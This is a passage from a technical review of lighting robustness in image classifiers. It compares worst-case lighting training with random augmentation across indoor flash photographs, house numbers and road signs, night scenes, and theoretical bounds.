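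It is less clear how reliable the 3.5-point gap is, because Wong and Kolter don't report the spread across scenes or repeated training runs. The 30 test scenes contain millions of pixels, but a model tends to get pixels from the same scene right or wrong together, so the effective sample size is closer to 30. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 10 points across scenes, its average over 30 scenes would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. A gap of 3.5 points would then be fairly convincing, while a gap of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

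Two features of the experiment also favour training on the real photographs. Wong and Kolter tuned the learning rate for that method and reused it for the others. The training photographs show the same 25 flash directions as the test photographs, so the test measures performance in new rooms under familiar light. The methods could rank differently under a ceiling lamp or sunlight from a window. But the autoencoder learned from photographs of the same kind, so the learned set has no obvious advantage under unfamiliar light either.

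### What the attack measured

The attack's test images came from the same generator used for worst-case training. The last column of the table therefore shows how well each model performs on the generator's worst images, and some of the gain may come from the model adapting to that generator's style. The dataset has 25 real photographs of each scene, so each model could also have been scored on the photograph of each scene it handled worst, but the study doesn't report this test.

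The strongest attack also goes beyond what a lighting set should contain. Wong and Kolter note that at the full radius of 17, the pictures begin to show dark shadows that hide objects. A model that still gets those objects right is probably guessing from the surroundings. At a radius of 7.35, which covers half of the real lighting codes, worst-case training beats training on real photographs by only 1.4 points, compared with 8.3 at the full radius. Most of its lead therefore comes from the part of the set that is least like real light.

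Wong and Kolter also used randomized smoothing to train a model with guaranteed robustness. The method adds random noise to the code many times, generates an image from each noisy version, and takes the label that the model gives most often. If that label leads by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees (here with high statistical confidence) that the method gives the same label for every code within a certain radius. At their noise level of 6.90, a radius of 7.35 requires the model to give that label to at least about 86 per cent of the noisy versions.

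The model reached that standard on 12.4 per cent of pixels. Its accuracy under real lights was 30.7 per cent, below the 37.2 per cent of the model trained under only one light. The likely cause is the noise. At 6.90 for each of 256 numbers, it has a length of about 110, more than six times the radius of the lighting set, so the model was trained on pictures far outside the range of real light. The guarantee also covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and the generator only approximates pictures taken under a real lamp.

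### Where the learned set beat the real examples

In the study's second experiment, training on the learned set did give better results. Wong and Kolter used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with twelve digital corruptions. These included several blurs, artificial snow, frost and fog, and changes in brightness and contrast. The researchers trained one group of models directly on the corrupted pictures and another on pictures from an autoencoder that had learned the corruptions.

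| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | The twelve corruptions | Three new corruptions | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted only | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| Corrupted pictures directly | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| Worst case from the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |

Training on random samples from the learned set beat training on the corrupted pictures by 3 to 5 points on every measure without an attack. One plausible reason is that the original data has each corruption at a single, severe strength, while the generator can also produce milder versions and mixtures of two. The flash photographs, by contrast, already cover the directions of light fairly evenly, so a generator can add less. The generator for them also had only about a thousand scenes to learn from, compared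 with 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10.

In both experiments, though, the search itself did next to nothing for ordinary performance. Compared with random samples, it changed accuracy by +0.2 points under real lights and by −0.2 on the twelve corruptions. (Under attack, the paper's text overstates the gain. It gives direct training 17.8 per cent at a radius of 3.9, where the results table has 37.2.)

*ALA* (2022), which describes an attack on the lightness of photographs, reports a similar result. Fine-tuning a standard network on 6,000 attacked pictures and 6,000 originals raised its accuracy on part of ImageNet-C from 58.93 to 62.01 per cent. The corruptions in ImageNet-C are digital, so this gain, like the CIFAR-10 gains, is not evidence about real light.

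### Adversarial rendered light and real oranges

The search helped much more in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*. It added 25 points on real photographs in Liu and colleagues' orange experiment, compared with 0.2 points in Wong and Kolter's rooms.

The training procedure accounts for some of that difference. In each epoch, Liu and colleagues changed the light on each rendered orange until the network misclassified it, stopping after at most 30 steps so that the search would not simply turn the lights off. Small changes were enough to fool the network early in training, but later it took large ones, and the network still classified some oranges correctly after all 30 steps. The random light changed each lighting coefficient by at most 0.5 throughout training. The two conditions therefore differed in how much the light could change as well as in whether it was chosen to fool the network, and wider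 random changes might have closed part of the gap.

The experiment also lacks a condition with rendered oranges under ordinary light. When trained without any renderings, the network recognised only 4.6 per cent of the photographed oranges, even though CIFAR-100 includes oranges as a class. The projector's light may be one reason, but the plain laboratory setting and the camera may matter as much. The renderings had plain grey backgrounds, so they could have helped the network handle the plain setting even if the light on them had never changed.

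Wong and Kolter's result is better evidence about ordinary rooms than the orange experiment, because it covers many objects and materials. The orange experiment also lacks a comparison with training on real photographs taken under varied light, which worked best in Wong and Kolter's indoor tests.

### How real does the training light have to be?

If real photographs under varied light are the best training material, digital imitations of them might be the next best. Two later studies measure how far such imitations fall short. Neither involves a search for the worst light, so their results apply to random lighting augmentation.

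Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Gap in Data Augmentation*, photographed ten toy dogs between two lamps. They made two training sets of about 15,000 pictures each, one using 15 light settings (three colours at five strengths) and the other using a single setting. The test pictures showed the same toys while the lamps brightened and dimmed continuously. The team then tried two ways to improve the single-light set.

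For the first repair, they photographed a grey card under all 15 lighting settings and measured how much red, green and blue the camera recorded. They then multiplied the three colour channels of each single-light picture by the ratios between settings to simulate 15 lights. For the second, they randomly changed brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and ran 200 rounds of automatic tuning to find the best ranges. The table shows the test accuracy of six types of network, each reduced in size and trained on these photographs.

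| Network | Real varied light | One light | One light, grey-card recolouring | One light, tuned random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 98.1% | 34.7% | 86.4% | 89.7% |
| VGG | 99.5% | 32.4% | 88.6% | 90.2% |
| ResNet | 99.7% | 38.2% | 90.6% | 95.1% |
| EfficientNet | 99.6% | 37.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| ViT | 98.1% | 29.0% | 82.5% | 82.1% |
| Swin | 98.2% | 26.4% | 89.3% | 84.4% |

Digital changes recover most of the loss, but even with the better method, each network scores 5 to 16 points lower than it does with real varied light. The true gap is probably larger for the tuned changes, because Xiao and colleagues chose the ranges by accuracy on the test pictures.

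The remaining gap is surprising because the lamps stayed in place and changed only in strength and colour, which the grey-card method should reproduce exactly. The camera is a likely cause, since scaling a well-exposed picture reproduces neither saturation nor the noise of dark areas. Xiao and colleagues also note that their PNG files preserve the physical light less well than raw sensor data would. A change in the direction of the light, as in the flash photographs, would be even harder to imitate by scaling colours.

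The near-perfect scores in the first column need the same caution as the real photographs in Wong and Kolter's study. The training and test pictures share the same toys, lamps and camera, so scores of 98 to 99.7 per cent show how well a network can do when its training data already covers the test light, and don't predict how well it would do in somebody's living room.

The other study, *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (June 2026), compares simple image changes with ray tracing, which computes shading, shadows and reflections by following the paths of light through a virtual scene. Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues rendered about 100,000 views of a virtual house, each under ten lighting environments. They trained networks on these views, without labels, to give similar embeddings to pictures of the same place. Some networks also had a second output,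 which learned to group pictures by their lighting. The idea comes from theories of human vision in which the brain estimates the light in order to discount it, instead of learning to ignore it.

Zhu and colleagues then froze each network and trained one final layer to classify ImageNet photographs. With ray-traced light, the second output raised accuracy from 20.2 to 21.7 per cent, a gain several times the standard error over three runs. When adjustments to brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and gamma replaced ray tracing, accuracy rose from 18.0 to 18.4 per cent with the house pictures and from 20.9 to 21.4 with a set of ordinary photographs, both gains within the variation between runs. They conclude that simple adjustments are a limited substitute for physical light. They also report lower overall accuracy with the adjustments, but their tables give the two ImageNet tests different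 names, so comparisons within each kind of light are safer than comparisons between the two.

The gain in their study comes from giving the network information about the light, since the networks without the second output saw the same varied pictures. The gain was smaller on ExDark, a collection of about 12,000 real low-light photographs, where the network with the second output recognised 28.9 per cent of objects and the one without it 28.7 per cent. The part of the embedding devoted to content did slightly better alone, at 29.9 per cent. The second output helped more with naming the type of lighting in the photograph, which improved from 50.1 to 52.8 per cent.

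## Does worst-case lighting training help outdoors and at night?

In Wong and Kolter's tests on photographs of rooms, training on the worst light helped almost no more than training on random light. Tests on outdoor and night photographs mostly show the same. Training on pictures that software has brightened or darkened often raises accuracy on real photographs by 10 points or more. Choosing the most harmful of those pictures rarely adds more than 2 points, and searching harder for them often lowers accuracy. Most of this evidence comes from two projects. One trained a model to change the brightness of pictures of house numbers and road signs, and the other trained networks on darkened daytime photographs and tested them on real night scenes.

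### Learning a change of brightness from unpaired photographs

Wong and Kolter needed pairs of photographs of the same scene. The method of Robey and colleagues needs only two groups of photographs, for instance dark ones and bright ones, with no labels and no scene in common. A network called MUNIT learns to turn a picture from the first group into one that could belong to the second. It splits each picture into a content code, for what the two groups share (such as the digit), and a style code, for what differs (such as the brightness). To brighten a dark picture $x$, MUNIT keeps the content code $c(x)$, puts random numbers $\delta$ in place of the style code, and uses the decoder for bright pictures:

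$$G(x,\delta)=\mathrm{Dec}_{\text{bright}}\big(c(x),\,\delta\big)$$

During the generator's training, decoding an encoded picture must reproduce the original, encoding a translated picture must return the codes that produced it, and a second network must be unable to tell translated pictures from real bright photographs. The generator then stays fixed while the classifier trains.

The classifier trains on the original photographs and on translated copies with the same labels. Robey and colleagues propose three ways to choose $\delta$:

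- Model-based data augmentation draws several values at random and trains on all the resulting pictures.
- Model-based robust training draws several values at random and trains on the draw with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training follows the derivative of the loss for several steps, much as Wong and Kolter's search does.

The first is random lighting augmentation and the last is worst-case lighting training. Robey and colleagues also intend the middle one as a worst-case method, but their pseudocode makes it nearly random. It adds up the loss over a batch of photographs, 64 in the smaller experiments, and keeps the draw with the highest total instead of the worst version of each photograph. If one photograph's loss has a standard deviation of $s$ as $\delta$ changes, the average over 64 photographs has a standard deviation of only $s/8$, and keeping the worst of ten batches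 raises the average loss by about $0.2\,s$. Choosing separately for each photograph would raise it by about $1.5\,s$.

### Sorting real photographs by brightness

To test real changes in brightness, Robey and colleagues sorted the pictures in two existing datasets by mean pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. The datasets were SVHN, which contains house numbers cropped from Google Street View, and GTSRB, which contains German road signs. They counted house numbers as dark below 60 and bright above 180, and signs as dark below 40 and bright above 170, choosing these limits by eye. They trained the networks on dark pictures and tested them on bright ones, the reverse of training a car's network by day and using it at night. In a second pair of tests, they sorted the pictures by contrast, the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values.

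The comparison includes ordinary training, adversarial training against pixel changes of up to 8 levels, and ADDA, a domain-adaptation method that uses unlabelled examples to adjust a network to a new kind of picture. ADDA used the same unlabelled bright pictures as MUNIT. The table gives accuracy in per cent on real photographs.

| Shift, low to high | Ordinary | Pixel-bounded adversarial | ADDA | Three random draws | Worst of ten draws | Gradient search |
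|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN brightness | 30.5 | 36.2 | 60.1 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| SVHN contrast | 55.9 | 57.9 | 54.6 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| GTSRB brightness | 40.3 | 34.7 | 27.6 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| GTSRB contrast | 44.5 | 41.9 | 14.7 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 55.1 |

Training against small pixel changes helped little on house numbers and slightly hurt on road signs, consistent with the earlier point that a pixel limit does not describe changes in light. Training on random draws from the generator scored 8 to 39 points higher than ordinary training. Training on the worst of ten draws scored within about 2 points of random draws, as the batch calculation would predict. Gradient search, the only real worst-case method here, scored 14 to 19 points below random draws in three tests and 16.5 points above them in the fourth, which changed the brightness of road signs.

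A second experiment on SVHN brightness varied the number of draws or search steps. With a single draw, the first two methods are identical, yet they scored 81.7 and 81.2 per cent, so a difference of half a point is within the variation between runs. The worst of twenty draws reached 83.2 per cent. Gradient search scored 81.9 per cent with one step and 75.6 per cent with five. Robey and colleagues suggest that more steps find more challenging pictures, but training on those pictures evidently did not help on real bright photographs.

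These scores are all well above those in the table, although both experiments have the same label. Gradient search with ten steps scores 75.7 per cent here and 52.2 per cent in the table, and the worst of ten draws scores 82.6 and 70.9 per cent. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but whatever caused it affected the scores more than the choice between random draws and the worst of several did.

The quality of the generator also affected the classifiers' accuracy. Robey and colleagues saved MUNIT at several points in its training on the contrast shift and trained a classifier with each version. The earliest version produced noise, and the classifier trained with it did no better than one trained the ordinary way. Later versions produced more realistic images and led to more accurate classifiers.

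### A second set of results, with a different winner

Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), presents the same project with different experiments. These include a shift from bright to dark, and they distinguish between a single random draw and the worst of ten. Each figure in the table is an average over five trials.

| Training pictures → test pictures | Ordinary | One random draw | Five random draws | Worst of ten draws | Gradient search |
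|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, bright → dark | 33.3 | 68.2 | 63.2 | 66.5 | 19.3 |
| SVHN, medium → all | 61.7 | 73.9 | 68.7 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| GTSRB, dark → bright | 65.0 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 79.1 | 74.8 |

Training on one random draw per photograph beat training on the worst of ten on house numbers (SVHN) and came within a point of it on road signs (GTSRB). Gradient search scored below ordinary training on both SVHN shifts. It had won clearly on GTSRB brightness in the other experiment, but here it came last of the four generator methods. The two sign tests differ: the thesis uses only the ten largest sign classes, and its ordinary network scores 65.0 per cent, compared with 40.3 in the other experiment. Still, the one clear win for worst-case training on real brightness changes was not repeated in a similar test.

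Robey's explanation is that gradient search stays close to its starting point and so produces similar pictures, while random draws cover the whole range of $\delta$. The search may also have found badly drawn pictures, as Wong and Kolter's warning about generators suggests, and a classifier learns nothing from an illegible house number. The published scores don't distinguish between these two explanations.

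Some of the dark pictures may show dark surfaces rather than dim light. The thesis calls the dark house numbers "night", but Street View pictures are usually taken on clear days. A white number on a black door has a low mean pixel value even at noon, so sorting by that value doesn't separate dark surfaces from dim light. The generator may then have learned to change the color of doors as well as to dim them, which would still raise the score on this test. The same doubt applies less strongly to road signs because they use a small set of standard paints.

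The results on sorted photographs also lack a simple baseline. Neither table of real-photograph results includes multiplying all the pixels of a picture by a random factor, which is the simplest way to turn a dark photograph into a bright one. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how much of the gain required a learned generator.

The generator can be used on datasets other than the one it learned from. After learning brightness changes from GTSRB, it raised accuracy on darkened signs from CURE-TSR from 47.6 to 73.0 per cent with one random draw, to 71.4 with the worst of ten draws, and to 67.8 with gradient search. (The 2020 paper lists the same 73.0 under the worst-of-several method.) On CURE-TSR signs with altered exposure, only gradient search helped, raising accuracy from 66.0 to 72.8 per cent. The makers of CURE-TSR produced both changes digitally, so neither result is evidence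 about real light.

### Darkening pictures to change what the network computes

Real night photographs enter with Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity Min-Max*, who train without any night pictures. They use a darkening network $D$ to turn a daytime picture $I$ into a dark one. A feature extractor $F$, the part of the recogniser before the final decision, converts both pictures into lists of numbers. The aim is

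$$\max_{F}\;\min_{D}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(F(I),\,F(D(I))\big)$$

where sim is cosine similarity. The inner problem looks for the darkening that changes the features most, and the outer problem adjusts the recogniser so that the features of the dark and the bright picture agree again. The correct label plays no part in the search.

Left alone, $D$ would produce black pictures and $F$ would give every picture the same features, so both need restrictions. The darkening network may only apply a curve to each pixel,

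$$h(x)=\alpha x^2+(1-\alpha)x$$

eight times in a row, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and free to differ from pixel to pixel. With $\alpha=0.5$, a pixel of 0.8 ends at about 0.05 and a pixel of 0.2 at about 0.001. The first was 4 times as bright as the second and is now more than 40 times as bright, whereas a shorter exposure would keep the ratio at 4. The curve therefore crushes dark detail more than dimming alone would. An extra adjustment lets white pixels darken too, and further terms hold the picture to a chosen brightness, limit colour casts and keep $\alpha$ fairly smooth within objects.

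Luo and colleagues solve each of the two problems only once. They train $D$ against the frozen daytime network, then freeze $D$ and train the recogniser on daytime and darkened pictures together. $D$ therefore never adapts to the improved recogniser, as it would in full worst-case training. When they did alternate between the two, which they had expected to be unstable, accuracy on real night photographs fell from 65.87 to 63.84 per cent.

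### How much the worst-case step adds at night

The classification test uses CODaN, a collection with ten kinds of everyday object, 10,000 daytime training photographs, and separate test photographs from day and night. Its pictures come from ImageNet, COCO and ExDark, and ExDark, the low-light collection from the previous section, presumably supplies most of the night ones. Luo and colleagues switched parts of their method off one at a time on a ResNet-18, a small standard network:

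| Training | Accuracy on real night photographs |
|---|---|
| Daytime photographs only | 53.32% |
| Fixed brightness reduction, features aligned | 57.96% |
| Fixed gamma curve, features aligned | 63.96% |
| Learned darkening, no similarity terms | 64.08% |
| Learned darkening with features aligned, no worst-case term | 64.56% |
| Learned darkening with worst-case term, features not aligned | 64.88% |
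| Full method | 65.87% |

Ordinary training on darkened pictures, without search or feature alignment, gains 10.8 points, compared with 12.6 for the full method. Adding the worst-case term to feature alignment gains another 1.3 points. A fixed gamma curve, which raises every pixel value to the same power, comes within 2 points of the full method. Luo and colleagues tried several strengths for the fixed curves and reported the best, so the reported 63.96 may be slightly too high.

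The 1.3-point gain could be due to chance. The full method's score is an average of three runs, and the paper doesn't report how much they varied. Other researchers who trained the same kind of network on CODaN found standard deviations of around 1 point between runs. If the runs here varied as much, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. The worst-case term also helped by 0.8 points when the features were not aligned, which is some reason to think the effect is real but small.

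The full method beat its daytime baseline on three other tasks as well:

- In labelling every pixel of night street scenes, it raised the score from 34.3 to 44.9 on Nighttime Driving and from 30.6 to 40.2 on Dark Zurich. The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class by the area that either covers, then averages over classes.
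- In recognising places in Tokyo 24/7, a set of city views from different times of day, it raised mean average precision from 85.0 to 90.4 per cent.
- In naming actions in ARID, a set of dark videos, it raised accuracy from 47.0 to 51.5 per cent.

The main paper separates the effect of the worst-case search from that of plain darkening only on CODaN. If darkening accounts for as much of the gain elsewhere, the search also adds about a point on street scenes, but that is an extrapolation.

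### A layer that divides out the brightness

A network can also ignore the strength of the light by design. Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, replaced the first layer of a network with an edge detector whose output hardly depends on how bright the scene is. Their best version, which they call W, divides the change in brightness between neighbouring points by the local brightness:

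$$W_x=\frac{E_x}{E}$$

Here $E$ is the brightness and $E_x$ its rate of change from left to right. If the light drops to a tenth, both fall to a tenth, so $W_x$ stays the same. The layer also computes matching terms for the vertical direction and for colour, then combines them into one edge map.

The detector first blurs the picture to suppress noise, and the network learns the amount of blur from daytime pictures. Too little blur leaves noise in the map, and too much removes detail. The learned amount also worked best at night.

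Other versions of the layer ignore shading and shadow edges, but they did worse than W at night because they miss edges between weakly coloured surfaces and amplify noise in dark areas. W still marks the border of a cast shadow, so a network that handles night better by using W has no obvious protection against a triangular shadow on a sign.

Lengyel and colleagues created CODaN for this work. They trained each network with and without random changes of brightness, contrast, hue and saturation:

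| Network and training | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18, no random changes | 79.0% | 36.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, random changes | 80.4% | 48.3% |
| W layer, no random changes | 79.7% | 53.6% |
| W layer, random changes | 81.5% | 59.7% |

Random digital changes raised night accuracy by 12.3 points without lowering daytime accuracy, though similar changes did not help in the studio tests of Baek and colleagues. One likely reason is that Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a network already trained on a much larger collection, while the CODaN networks seem to have been trained from scratch on 10,000 daytime pictures and so had far more to gain from variety.

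The ordinary network with random changes scores 48.3 per cent here, while the baseline of Luo and colleagues scores 53.3 per cent on the same collection with the same network design. This 5-point gap is four times the gain from the worst-case term, so comparisons within either paper are much more reliable than comparisons between them.

The W layer discards much of a picture's colour, a drawback that may not show up with these ten object classes. Performance fell when Lengyel and colleagues fed the network the original picture along with the edge map. Colour can matter for reading a road sign, as it did for the robot arm with the red and blue balls.

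### Generated night pictures and brightened test pictures

MAET also tries to make day and night pictures look alike. It imitates a camera's internal processing to generate dark, noisy pictures. Luo and colleagues report that their own version of MAET reached 56.5 per cent accuracy on CODaN, about 3 points above the daytime baseline and 9 below their method. On street scenes it did worse than no adaptation, which they attribute to too much noise in the generated pictures. Physically motivated darkening therefore isn't necessarily better than a simple curve. MAET's settings also depend on the camera sensor, which limits how well they transfer to other datasets.

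Brightening software instead lightens the test picture. Six such programs raised CODaN accuracy to between 56.7 and 58.7 per cent. All six lowered the score on the two sets of street scenes, probably because headlights and street lamps interfere with the brightening.

The next table compares these methods, by mIoU, with others trained on real night pictures. Lengyel and colleagues collected the scores for the night-trained methods from the original papers.

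| Method | Real night pictures in training | Nighttime Driving | Dark Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime training only | No | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| Best of six brightening programs | No | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| MAET, generated dark pictures | No | 28.1 | 26.4 |
| W layer | No | 41.6 | 34.5 |
| Similarity Min-Max | No | 44.9 | 40.2 |
| AdaptSegNet | Yes | 34.5 | 30.4 |
| DMAda | Yes | 41.6 | 32.1 |
| Day2Night, conversion between day and night | Yes | 45.1 | not given |
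| GCMA | Yes | 45.6 | 42.0 |
| MGCDA | Yes | 49.4 | 42.5 |

AdaptSegNet gained almost nothing from night pictures, so using them does not always help. But the best method that used them beat Similarity Min-Max by 4.5 points on one test set and 2.3 on the other, despite coming out three years earlier. Both sets are small, with 50 coarsely labelled pictures in Nighttime Driving and 151 pictures in Dark Zurich, so differences of a point or two in this table mean little.

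Training on night pictures gives almost no advantage in place recognition. The best method that trained on them reached 90.5 per cent on Tokyo 24/7, against 90.4 for Similarity Min-Max, which did not. The task compares two views of the same building, so a network may need only to ignore the light, whereas labelling a street scene also requires it to recognise things that appear only at night, such as lit windows.

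### Newer methods that learn from unlabelled night pictures

Later work on street scenes mostly allows training on night pictures. The usual approach is to train a network on labelled daytime scenes from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, and then have it label night pictures. Training continues on its more reliable guesses, which are treated as correct. This requires night photographs, but nobody has to label them.

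*PIG* (2024) reports gains over DAFormer, an earlier method of this kind, of 7.9 points of mIoU on NightCity, 6.3 on the night part of ACDC (a collection of street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness) and 0.9 on Dark Zurich. It also beat methods that need matched day and night pictures of the same places. *CoDA* (2024) trained on unlabelled ACDC pictures from all four conditions and beat MIC, another earlier method, by 9.2 points on ACDC's night scenes. It beat MIC by only 0.6 points each on Nighttime Driving and on night pictures from BDD100K, an American driving collection.

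A method's lead can therefore shrink from 9 points to less than 1 when the night scenes come from somewhere else. This is a further reason for caution about the worst-case term's 1.3-point gain, which comes from a single collection. Both methods' gains come from real night pictures, which include the glare, noise and motion blur that a darkening curve leaves out, and neither method searches for harmful light.

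### Larger networks, and networks trained on shadows

The networks in the two main projects are small or old by the standards of 2026. Robey and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers for house numbers and signs, and Luo and colleagues used ResNets, which date from 2015. A large model trained on web photographs has already seen many night pictures, so training on darkened daytime pictures would probably help it less. Many of the newer vision-language models in *SynDORBench* still did clearly worse at night than by day, but we can't assume they would gain the 12 points that a ResNet-18 trained only on daytime pictures did.

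There is less evidence on networks trained against shadows or spots of light. The sign studies by Zhong and colleagues, Hsiao and colleagues, and the team that added edge maps do not separately report their defended networks' accuracy on real shaded or night signs. Robey and colleagues report gains on CURE-TSR signs with shadows, but those shadows are digital. They also used real dark signs from GTSRB, but only to train networks that they then tested on bright signs.

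## Why would robustness to the worst light carry over to ordinary light, or fail to?

On photographs of rooms, house numbers and night scenes, searching for the worst light during training added little to the gains from random changes of light. This is surprising because a short argument seems to prove that a model that withstands the worst light must also do well in every other light. The argument is correct, but its conclusion is weaker than it appears.

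### The guarantee and an example

Suppose that natural light changes each image $x$ by some $u$ drawn from a distribution $P$, and that every change $P$ can produce lies in the lighting set $\mathcal U(x)$. Then

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_{u\sim P}\;\ell\big(f_w(R(x,u)),y\big)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\max_{u\in\mathcal U(x)}\ell\big(f_w(R(x,u)),y\big)$$

The inequality holds because an average can't exceed its largest term. Worst-case training tries to minimise the right-hand side. For example, a model with a true robust accuracy of 80 per cent gets at least 80 per cent right in any natural light that the set contains, as long as the objects are of the same kind.

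The bound is useful because $P$ doesn't appear on the right, so an engineer can apply it without knowing how often each kind of light occurs. But no one can improve it without some knowledge of $P$, because $P$ could put every image in its own worst light, and then the two sides would be equal.

In an invented example, two sign readers, A and B, have different error rates at noon, at dusk and in hard shadow. The light on an open road is 90 per cent noon, 9 per cent dusk and 1 per cent hard shadow, while on an avenue of trees the proportions are 40, 10 and 50 per cent.

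| Light | Errors, model A | Errors, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 5% | 8% |
| Dusk | 10% | 9% |
| Hard shadow | 60% | 20% |
| Open road, all light | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| Avenue of trees, all light | 33.0% | 14.1% |

Model B has a much better worst case, and on the avenue it makes fewer than half as many errors. On the open road it is the worse choice, because out of 10,000 signs it avoids 40 errors in hard shadow and 9 at dusk but makes 270 more at noon. If dusk stays at 9 per cent of the images, the two models make the same number of errors when hard shadow reaches about 6 per cent. So the engineer needs at least a rough idea of how often each kind of light occurs to choose well, but doesn't need exact frequencies.

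The guarantee for B is also weaker than the table suggests. In a test of robust accuracy, the attacker can choose a different light for each sign. If the signs that B misreads at noon and dusk are among those it misreads in shadow, its worst-case error is 20 per cent, but if no sign fails in two kinds of light, it is 8 + 9 + 20, or 37 per cent. In ordinary weather, no one chooses the light for each sign. If every sign meets the three kinds of light in the same proportions, B's error can't exceed 20 per cent, whatever those proportions are.

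Night lies outside the set, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. If a quarter of the images come from night, B's overall error is guaranteed only to be at most 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 100, or 40 per cent, because B could get every night image wrong. We can't tell from the three measured error rates whether B would do better or worse than A at night.

### Five ways to lose the benefit

Real light can fall slightly outside the set. Wong and Kolter's containment criterion allows for this, since it requires only that the set contain a picture within some distance of the real photograph. The bound then needs an extra term for how much the loss can change over that distance. The closest pictures in their learned set were off by about 20 brightness levels, and an attacker can change a network's answer with noise of only a few levels. The mismatch between a generator and a real lamp isn't designed to fool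 the network, so its effect is probably much smaller, though this isn't guaranteed.

A valid bound can also be too loose to help choose between models. Of Wong and Kolter's models, the one trained on worst-case light had the higher worst-case accuracy, but the one trained on real photographs did better under real lights.

Robustness may also fail to carry over because the search for the worst light is imperfect. The guarantee concerns the true maximum loss, but training and testing use the worst light that an optimizer found. The natural loss can therefore exceed the loss the optimizer found, even though it stays below the true maximum. Hill-climbing methods stop at a local peak, and a particle swarm may never reach the harmful part of the set. Certified methods such as randomized smoothing do give a true upper limit, but indoors they greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

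Widening the set of lighting changes to be safe creates the opposite problem. Suppose the set includes total darkness and the model must tell 43 equally common signs apart. Every sign then has the same black picture in its set, and the model gives that picture one answer, so robust accuracy can't exceed 1 in 43, or 2.3 per cent. The training objective also no longer separates useful networks from useless ones. The average loss on black pictures is at least $\ln 43 \approx 3.76$, which a model reaches by giving all 43 signs equal probability. A network that does this for every picture, bright or dark, has a worst-case loss of 3.76, the same as a network that reads signs perfectly by day and gives equal probabilities only in the dark.

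The last problem arises even with a sensible set and a perfect search. A network of limited size, trained on limited data, may have to give up accuracy in common light to gain it in rare light, as model B did. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that worst-case training overcompensates for rare events because it treats a one-in-a-million change like any other. They replace the maximum with the smallest number $t$ that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$, which for lighting changes drawn from a distribution $r$ would be

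$$\min_w\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf\big\{t:\;\mathbb P_{u\sim r}\big[\ell(f_w(R(x,u)),y)>t\big]\le\rho\big\}\Big]$$

With $\rho$ near zero, this is almost worst-case training. With $\rho$ at 5 per cent, training does not penalise a model for failing when the lamp stands in a particular 5-degree band out of 180, because fewer than 3 per cent of random draws land there. With $\rho$ at 1 per cent, that failure is penalised in full. On CIFAR-10, the method beat all the alternatives tested by six points when success meant withstanding 99 per cent of small pixel changes. The experiments used only pixel changes, though the theory also covers learned sets such as those of Wong and Kolter.

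The drawback is that someone must now specify $r$. If $r$ is uniform over the lamp's positions, a band that covers 3 per cent of them may still include the evening sun on every west-facing road. Ignoring that band would be a bad mistake, and avoiding the mistake requires knowing how often each position of the light occurs, which worst-case training was meant to make unnecessary.

### Learning to rely on the wrong thing

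A model may meet a worst-case objective by using parts of the picture that the attack can't change, even if they don't determine the label. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports that adversarial training makes networks rely more on spurious features, which are correlated with the label in the training pictures but don't determine it. The usual example is a bird classifier that learns to identify water birds by the water behind them and fails when the birds appear elsewhere.

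Adversarial training doesn't always reduce a model's reliance on spurious features. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies a simplified problem with one true and one spurious feature, and checks its mathematics on synthetic data. When the spurious correlation is moderate, training with perturbations that change each input value by a limited amount reduces reliance on the spurious feature over a wide range of conditions. When the correlation is extreme, this happens only if the true feature is easier to learn than the spurious one. Otherwise the model relies on the spurious feature more than before.

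Neither study involves light, but a similar effect is easy to imagine with shadows. The shadow attack on signs darkens only pixels on the sign. If the crop also shows some of the street behind it, and signs with high speed limits mostly appear against open sky, a network trained on shadowed signs could lower its loss by relying on the sky. It would then look more robust to shadows but do worse on a high speed limit sign in front of trees. This is a conjecture, but it shows how a network could improve against an attack while becoming less accurate on ordinary images.

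### The cone of pictures that one object can produce

Beyond the bound, Robey and colleagues write that a classifier trained on the worst variations would ideally become invariant to them. For light, that would mean giving the same answer however the lighting changes. The error rate would then be the same at noon, at dusk and in shadow, so how often each condition occurs would no longer matter. How close a model can come to this depends on whether different objects can produce the same picture.

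Belhumeur and Kriegman (1998), in *What Is the Set of Images of an Object*, treat a photograph with $n$ pixels as a point in a space with $n$ dimensions, one for the brightness of each pixel. They ask which points one object can reach when only the light changes. Because light adds, an object that can produce two pictures can also produce their sum, even if each is first brightened or dimmed. The set of pictures is therefore a convex cone with the black picture at its tip. The argument holds for any shape or material.

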